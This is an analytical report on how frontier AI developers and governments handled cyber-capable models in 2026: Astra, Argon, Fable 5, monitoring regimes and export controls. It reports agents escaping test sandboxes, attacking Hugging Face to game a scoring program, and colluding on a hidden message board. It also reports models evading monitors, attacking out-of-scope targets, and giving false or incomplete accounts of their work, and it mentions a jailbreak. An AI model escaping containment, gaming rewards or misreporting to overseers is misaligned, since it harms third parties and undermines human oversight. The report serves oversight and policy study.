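OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical hacking skill in Astra. It published the finding the next day, after telling a news outlet. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of hacking risk. A White House official told the outlet that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

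After the expert trials against a browser and an operating system, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI had a written rule that applied, which required it to protect a Critical model during development as well as before release.

OpenAI built a test to see whether Astra might take unauthorised actions on its own. The test was based on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. With both models' hacking safeguards turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried.

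On September 1, OpenAI announced the Critical rating and said in the same post that it had concluded the safeguards were good enough for release. It declined to give a release date that day, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026), and the release began two days later. OpenAI had been preparing for a possible Critical rating since the first warning on August 7, 27 days before the release, so the decision was less hasty than the two-day gap suggests. But outsiders had little time to question the evidence, because OpenAI was withholding much of the detail until it published the system card at launch.

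OpenAI held back Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions from the general release and gave them to a small group of "alpha testers". According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI wouldn't name the companies.

Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that without safeguards these skills "could also make attackers more effective". OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue after watching how the first group used the model, and was still widening that testing in November.

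The threshold doesn't account for all 27 days. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that Astra was some weeks late because everything had stopped after the Hugging Face incident and the company then took extra time over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also gives the incident and the possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. Astra was not involved in the incident, but the pause would probably have delayed it even if OpenAI had rated it only High. The threshold added a requirement to protect the model during development and gave outsiders a published standard for judging the release.

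### Gemini 4 Argon, September 30

Google said Argon had a leading ability to find and fix critical software flaws. Its main example was a flaw that early testers found in software used by hospitals around the world. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and other advanced models had missed it. This is a company's account of a single success, so it doesn't show how Argon compares with Astra or Mythos 5.1.

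If Argon had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, Google would need a safety case before general release. A trial with security firms could produce evidence for that case, though Google DeepMind's framework doesn't require the company to start with them.

Google could already run such a trial through the Fairwind Program, which it had launched on September 2. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes the program as limited access for governments and trusted partners. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets each organisation and admits only approved teams, and partners may not resell or share their access.

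Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, explained the decision by saying that releasing such a capable model safely "requires a phased approach". Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company wanted to prevent misuse by hackers and hear from testers before releasing it widely. Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access.

These reasons would apply to almost any very capable model, whether or not it had crossed a threshold. Outsiders can't tell from them what result would have let Google release Argon to everyone at once, or what result would keep it restricted. Google planned to widen access once it considered the model robust enough, as Schenck (2026) reports in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*.

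Paying users of Google's API and subscribers to AI Ultra, one of its paid plans, were due to get access next, but on October 1 Google still had no public release date. On October 13 it published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a post about its approach to the model's safety and security.

### Is talk of danger a form of marketing?

Some critics dismissed the warnings about Mythos Preview as hype, as happened with GPT-2 in 2019. They have a point, because a developer that warns the public about a model also tells customers how capable it is. Restricting access can make the model seem more valuable, and the developer can sell protection against the danger it has described.

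Some of the evidence fits this charge. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical revenue stream and has made them a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Anthropic confidentially filed to go public just over a week before it released Fable 5, so it had a reason to impress investors. Outsiders also struggle to check developers' claims. Most could not use Mythos Preview, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

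Organizations that don't sell these models have confirmed some of the warnings about them, though true warnings can also help sales. UK AISI watched Mythos Preview complete a simulated attack on a company network, and Mozilla judged for itself how serious GPT-6 Cyber's Firefox findings were.

Marketing also explains the announcements better than the restrictions. A company that only wanted publicity could describe a frightening model and sell it with weak filters. Anthropic and OpenAI instead used filters whose false alarms irritated paying customers. OpenAI also wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", though outsiders can't check how large the cost was.

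Anthropic may have given up less than it seems by withholding Mythos Preview. Fable 5 launched at less than half of Mythos Preview's price, which suggests that the earlier model was expensive to run. Even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until the company had enough computing capacity. Anthropic might therefore have struggled to serve Mythos Preview to everyone in April, even if it had wanted to.

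A developer's commercial motive is a good reason to discount claims that only the developer can check, such as Google's story about the hospital software, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a skill that an outside tester has seen.

### Did the thresholds change the outcome?

The decisions differ most in how much each developer withheld and for how long:

| Model | Capability at issue | What was withheld | Who got it first | Time until wider release |
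|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Finding and exploiting zero-days | The whole model | Project Glasswing members and a few dozen other organisations | 63 days, in the form of Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hacking, biology and chemistry | The new model's help with most such requests | Everyone | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Hacking, biology and chemistry | The version without hacking blocks, from everyone outside the first group | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | 119 days until other security teams could apply for its successor |
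| GPT-6 Astra | Critical hacking skill | Advanced cybersecurity work | For that work, alpha testers including the US government | 27 days from first warning to release; about two months more for wider testing of the advanced functions |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Finding software flaws, with possible misuse by hackers | The whole model | Vetted security organisations and the US government | No date announced at launch |

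One reading is that the thresholds changed what developers released. The versions of Fable 5 and Astra that ordinary customers got wouldn't help write exploits, and Fable 5 wouldn't help with advanced biology either. The restriction on exploits made both models less useful to criminals who wanted one. OpenAI had also published its definition of Critical more than a year before Astra met it, so it couldn't tailor the definition to a model it wanted to sell.

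The other reading is that thresholds affected only when and in what form the models were sold, while commercial pressure ensured that they were sold. Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale within nine weeks of calling the first one too dangerous, and it widened its blocks partly to release the model sooner. Google published prices for Argon before it had a release date. The introductory rate was $2 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and $10 per million it writes, a fifth of Fable 5's launch price. Google evidently intended to sell Argon widely and was deciding when.

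Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI helps to decide between these explanations. OpenAI's policy had a hacking threshold and Anthropic's didn't, yet each company sold its model to the public with the hacking skills blocked and let vetted defenders use more of them. If thresholds had been the main cause, the companies' choices would probably have differed more. It seems more likely that both saw similar dangers in their tests and had the same reason to sell the harmless uses, which make up most of what the models can do. The comparison isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may have copied an arrangement that Anthropic had already tried.

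On this evidence, the test results mattered more than the thresholds, because they led developers to keep some skills from the public for months, sometimes when no written rule required it. The second reading is more convincing about the models as a whole, because Anthropic and OpenAI both found a way to sell theirs within weeks. The best counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved its planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, a problem that blocking a few skills for the public would not have fixed.

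## Why do safeguards now begin before release?

A model that can hack can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. A rule that takes effect at release comes too late to prevent this. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI has since paused training twice and added safeguards that apply from training onwards.

### What a release rule misses

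Much of a frontier model's training is reinforcement learning, often on tasks that involve running code or using other tools. Training may teach the model to cheat if cheating earns a reward, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Because a model's behaviour is less certain during training, OpenAI relies more on isolating the model and monitoring it.

Tests of hacking skill are riskier still, because testers tell the model to write exploits, often after switching off the safeguards that would make it refuse. If the model then attacks the wrong computer, the isolation of the test environment may be the only thing that stops it.

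OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the July incident. If so, its customers were using better-protected models than its researchers were.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test, when they got out of the test environment. They attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not discover until July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

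Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* repeats OpenAI's July explanation that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. An independent investigation by METR concluded in August that they seemed to have focused less on the answers than on how the scoring program worked. In both accounts, the agents did serious harm while trying to get a better score, without any malicious user.

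METR also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. An agent that found a way forward could share it with hundreds of others, so testing one agent alone would have missed much of the danger.

OpenAI then reviewed what its models had done elsewhere. The Australian government and the United Nations found that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive methods on their websites, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

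### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until August 28 and meanwhile used smaller runs to study the models' behavior and test the safeguards. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

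OpenAI used the time to rebuild its research systems so that breaking one part alone would not give a model access to the internet or other internal networks. It also extended its monitoring, which before the incident had focused on models that staff were using and on its main training runs. OpenAI considered these the riskiest and had not monitored some other training and testing with tools.

The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all tool use inside OpenAI. Detectors check the model's internal activity for each token it produces and pass anything worrying to slower AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern.

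If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. Pausing by default is sensible because an unnecessary pause wastes some computing time, while a real attack may spread to other companies. The 30-minute limit is also much shorter than the week OpenAI took in July, though it starts only once the system has detected something.

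Monitoring models adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to skip monitoring, especially for work that looks routine.

OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and restricts who can open them. A thief who copied one could run it without OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI also requires new Astra models to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, before staff can use them. After a model passes, OpenAI limits its use for an initial period before making it widely available within the company as a coding agent.

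### The September pause

These controls did not prevent another escape. On September 20, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

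During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they should not have been able to contact. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it restarted training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding what they were doing.

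By November, OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access and using its strongest models to continually test the barriers. This testing is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't show that none remain. A later model may succeed where the current ones fail, and a model might not report every route it finds.

Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, also found problems in the monitoring. They reported on October 22 that agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The reviewers had found it in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

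The September escape caused far less known harm than the July incident, but it came only three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new rules. That is a good reason not to depend on isolation alone, since a model that stays within its limits is safer when a barrier fails.

### Does a model stay within its authorised scope?

On September 1, OpenAI reported a test that paired the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoy systems that looked like tempting targets. Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

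Two days later, in Astra's launch post, OpenAI gave 48% for Sol and again 0% for Astra. It described the test there as measuring whether a model goes beyond the authorised target on difficult or impossible tasks, so it may have counted different runs or scored them differently. Sol broke the rules about half the time on either figure, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the comparison.

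OpenAI has also reported results for its specialist security models, and UK AISI has run a simulation of its own. The three tests had different conditions:

| Test | Conditions | What counted as a failure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's decoy test | Told to write exploits; hacking safeguards did not intervene | Trying to attack off-limits systems | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56%, or 48% in the launch post | Astra: 0% |
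| OpenAI's test of its security models | No deployment prompt, the standing instructions a model would get in real use | Exploiting services outside the permitted scope | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 5.51% | GPT-6 Cyber: 0.07% |
| UK AISI's simulation | A pre-release Astra; hacking classifiers off | Completing an attack on out-of-scope targets that nobody had requested | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | Astra: 29.2% |

Each row of the table is useful mainly for comparing the two models in it. The decoy test uses the hardest tasks available, where a model has the most to gain from finding another way to succeed. The same model would fail less often on a test with easier tasks or fewer opportunities to find one. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Cyber behaves ten times better than Sol, or that GPT-6 Cyber behaves slightly worse than Astra.

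Even that comparison may overstate GPT-6 Cyber's improvement. Its training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Vanguard USA. The model may therefore have learned to behave well in that situation without improving as much in unfamiliar ones.

UK AISI's result is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's, because Astra did worse than Sol. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of the institute's simulation runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on, without being asked. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, also cites outside tests in which Astra broke its limits.

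Skill may explain part of the difference between the two tests, because OpenAI counted attempts while the institute counted completed attacks. Sol may have tried to attack more than 6.3% of the time and sometimes failed. The figures show that Astra was willing to attack in a substantial share of runs, but they don't prove that it was nearly five times as willing as Sol.

The two tests also gave the models different opportunities to attack. The July failure was an attack on the systems around a test. Astra may have learned to avoid that without learning to leave a third party's software alone when it offers a route to the target. It might also have recognised OpenAI's decoys as a test. UK AISI used an early version with the hacking classifiers off, so customers would probably see such attacks less often. But developers use versions like that in their own tests, where the danger before release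 is greatest.

OpenAI's results in more ordinary work fall between these extremes. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had just refused to let it take an action. Halving the flags is an improvement, but much less reassuring than a score of zero. On September 9, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to warn that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

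A low failure rate can still be too high when many agents run at once. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.07% chance of breaking out of its scope, the chance of at least one doing so would be

1 − (1 − 0.0007)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 57%

At GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate of 5.51%, about 66 of the 1,200 would do it. Agents that can communicate are not independent, and in July one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. A developer therefore has to isolate agents from one another as well as train each one to behave well.

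Monitoring should catch some of the agents that misbehave, but OpenAI's sandbagging experiment showed that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. If monitors find no misbehavior, that is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior for Astra than it would be for Sol.

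### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the update it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user, and used outside tools and services when this could be risky.

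Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was less lazy.

Jain described a trade-off between safety and other goals. Users want a model that keeps working when a task gets hard, but a model that never gives up may continue in a way they didn't approve. A model that stops to ask about everything would be safer but much less useful.

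OpenAI had blocked a few skills with GPT-6 Astra, but that approach would not stop a model from misleading an honest customer about ordinary office work. The fault was in the model's behavior, so OpenAI had to change the model.

The decision is evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned release over a model's conduct. It was probably easier than withholding GPT-6 Astra would have been, because OpenAI still had a strong model to sell. Jain did not say what score GPT-6.1 would have needed, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI holds later models to the same standard.

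OpenAI never put GPT-6.1 on sale. It said the decision to shelve the model was separate from the September training pause, and it hoped to reuse the base model from which it had built GPT-6.1 for later GPT-6 models. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 off the market, though it may be milder or less frequent. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning.

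The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar test scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. But it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 behaves worse than GPT-6 Astra in real use. A count of confirmed violations per thousand real tasks, checked by outsiders, would be better evidence than more test scores.

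GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's researchers can use that capability to build the next model even if customers never get access to this one, so the protections need to cover internal use.

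## Who outside the company can check or overrule a release?

Outsiders often test frontier models before release, usually with the developer's permission, but few can stop the release. Governments have more power afterwards. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and in August the European Commission gained the legal power to order a recall.

### How Fable 5 went offline

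On June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national without a licence. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone within five hours of receiving the order.

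The trigger was a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about it promptly. Then Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of every developer's frontier models. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

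The administration gave several reasons. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, raised the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos.

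Officials were already losing trust in Anthropic before the launch. They had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that the company had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. A better filter on Fable 5 would not have addressed this worry, because it was about who had access to Mythos, the less restricted model.

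In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It wrote that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. No developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would, in Anthropic's view, stop nearly all new releases.

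The two sides also disagreed about the launch. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved it, while an official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and gone ahead anyway. Both statements may be true, because Anthropic had warned at launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks.

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in the report.

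This is strong evidence that the reported examples needed no unusual skill, but weaker evidence about the method, because a trick that gets an easy answer past a filter might also get a harder one past it. Anthropic says this trick didn't, but it was judging its own product. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter to the government.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that when lawmakers asked who did such evaluations, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so,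 the case for the order must have depended mostly on the models' availability abroad, or on information that officials did not disclose.

Politics may have played a part. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, which is hard to explain if those skills were the reason for the restriction.

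Officials had reason to take Amazon's warning seriously, and a pause of a few days to check it would have been defensible. But the ban lasted 18 days, which looks disproportionate on the public evidence because weaker, publicly sold models could match the examples behind it.

### The terms of the return

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier trained to block Amazon's method.

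Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists three commitments that Lutnick's letter attributes to Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing its models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give designated officials earlier access, before broad release, to models that advance skills relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power to help with the testing.

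The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's customers, who lost a product they had built on, had no say at any stage.

The government also influenced OpenAI's releases, with less publicity. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. Spencer Fane says OpenAI did so at the government's request. Such a request was difficult to refuse after June 12. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable.

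### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs an export licence. The department had often sent these letters to companies that sell chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One restricts exports for military intelligence uses in certain countries, an odd basis for an order covering every foreign national in the world. The other, in a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

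US export rules treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But people who use Fable 5 see only its answers, not its weights or code. The essay compares this with finished software, which the rules exempt from this control even though an expert can sometimes work out the original code from it. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model's skills by collecting its answers. The essay argues that this probably wouldn't be enough, because the bureau has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

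Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. The rules also cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as a working exploit, might qualify. That argument would support a ban on those answers, but to ban all use by foreigners, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block such answers.

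In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order on similar grounds, but the government lifted the controls a week later. The next developer to receive such a letter may therefore have to decide whether to obey it without knowing if it is lawful.

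### What outside testers get

CAISI is the US counterpart of UK AISI. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

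Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can veto a release. CAISI's tests are voluntary, and UK AISI was still testing Fable 5 at launch. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI has no permanent basis in law and that officials pushed out a new director four days into the job. It adds that the White House had been concerned about his past ties to Anthropic. A testing body that political appointees can reshape so easily would struggle to convince the public that its findings are independent.

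Private evaluators depend even more on the developer's goodwill. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The EU's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers can usually find obvious weaknesses, but they seldom have time to design new tests or rerun ones that failed. A drawback of longer testing is that the developer may change the model partway through.

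Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, so that developers, testers and regulators can say more exactly what a tester received:

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with safeguards off or the model's reasoning visible | Basic facts, such as which safeguards exist | A minor update or a low-risk model |
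| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model further on their own data and see some of its internal activity | How the developer ran its tests and how well its filters perform | A large gain in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Examine and alter the model's internal activity, and test its classifiers separately | Full test reports and transcripts | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

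Deeper access matters most when a model might hide what it can do. Testers who see only the model's answers may mistake a refusal or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) for a lack of skill. Further training or a look at the model's internal activity can sometimes reveal a skill that prompts don't. Deeper access also creates a security risk, because a tester who can examine the model's internals might learn enough to copy parts of it or defeat its filters. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting testers work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, which would reduce that risk.

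In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within the company. This could solve evaluators' lack of time, because they can follow a model through training instead of first getting access a week before launch.

Reviews published since then suggest that closer access helps outsiders find problems. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring that a tester who could only send prompts would probably have missed. But they had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they reported in October, and METR's November review of Anthropic covered the models the company had in July. An embedded evaluator needs the right to check repairs and publish quickly. Otherwise, the findings may come too late to inform the decision.

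### Duties to publish, to test and to withhold

Most of the new laws require developers to publish information. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

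Neither California nor Illinois requires developers to pass an outside test before releasing a model. California only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. Illinois will go further by requiring annual audits from 2028. These audits can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but they could miss several releases because they happen only once a year.

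The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the serious risks they find. The code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, adds that outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access. The code doesn't define "appropriate" precisely, and Charnock and colleagues defined their three levels of access partly to fill that gap.

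Laws less often require developers to withhold a model. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, but doesn't require those frameworks to include a promise to withhold dangerous models.

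The European Commission has the clearest legal power to intervene. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they start selling a model. An order covers only the European market, so a company could comply and keep selling the same model elsewhere.

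### Washington's voluntary route

Ten days before the order against Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The National Security Agency would run classified tests of models' hacking skill, which would help determine which models the scheme covers. The executive order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

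A 30-day window would just cover the 20 business days in the EU's code. But the White House finished the framework on August 3 without disclosing the document, the measures it would use or the starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, since a developer that knew the questions in advance could train its model to do badly on them. That doesn't justify hiding the procedure, which developers need to plan a release.

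Kessler told lawmakers that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. So the voluntary scheme has a penalty, but no published rule describes what would trigger it.

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, a team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the accord as working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

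The accord is not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, so each company can choose an auditor it is comfortable with. The board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems, but none of the four layers requires anyone to delay a release.

The companies met administration officials on December 3 and agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same January date. A separate government task force, which Trump announced on October 4, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI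 Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026)). For now, an auditor who found a serious fault in an American model could tell the company's board, which would decide whether to act.

### Discretion, licence or recall

The case for leaving the decision to developers is that they know their models best and can act fastest. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, without an order from anyone. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that controls that slow American developers would make the country fall behind, and that criminals don't care about export rules. But people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a bad release, while the developer loses money by waiting and may be less careful in a bad quarter.

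A licensing requirement would let officials decide on a release before anyone outside the company could misuse the model, and it could apply to every developer. Days before the ban, Amodei had proposed a narrower version, in which the government could block a model that third-party testing had found unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted protection against political favouritism, and his company's experience soon showed why. A government that dislikes a developer could leave its licence application unanswered. Licensing would also delay harmless models, and officials would have the same weak evidence about biology risks that developers have.

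A licensing system would still need a power to recall models. If Anthropic's account is right, the government tested and approved Fable 5, and the jailbreak came to light anyway. With a licence, the model would probably have been released on the same day and run into the same trouble.

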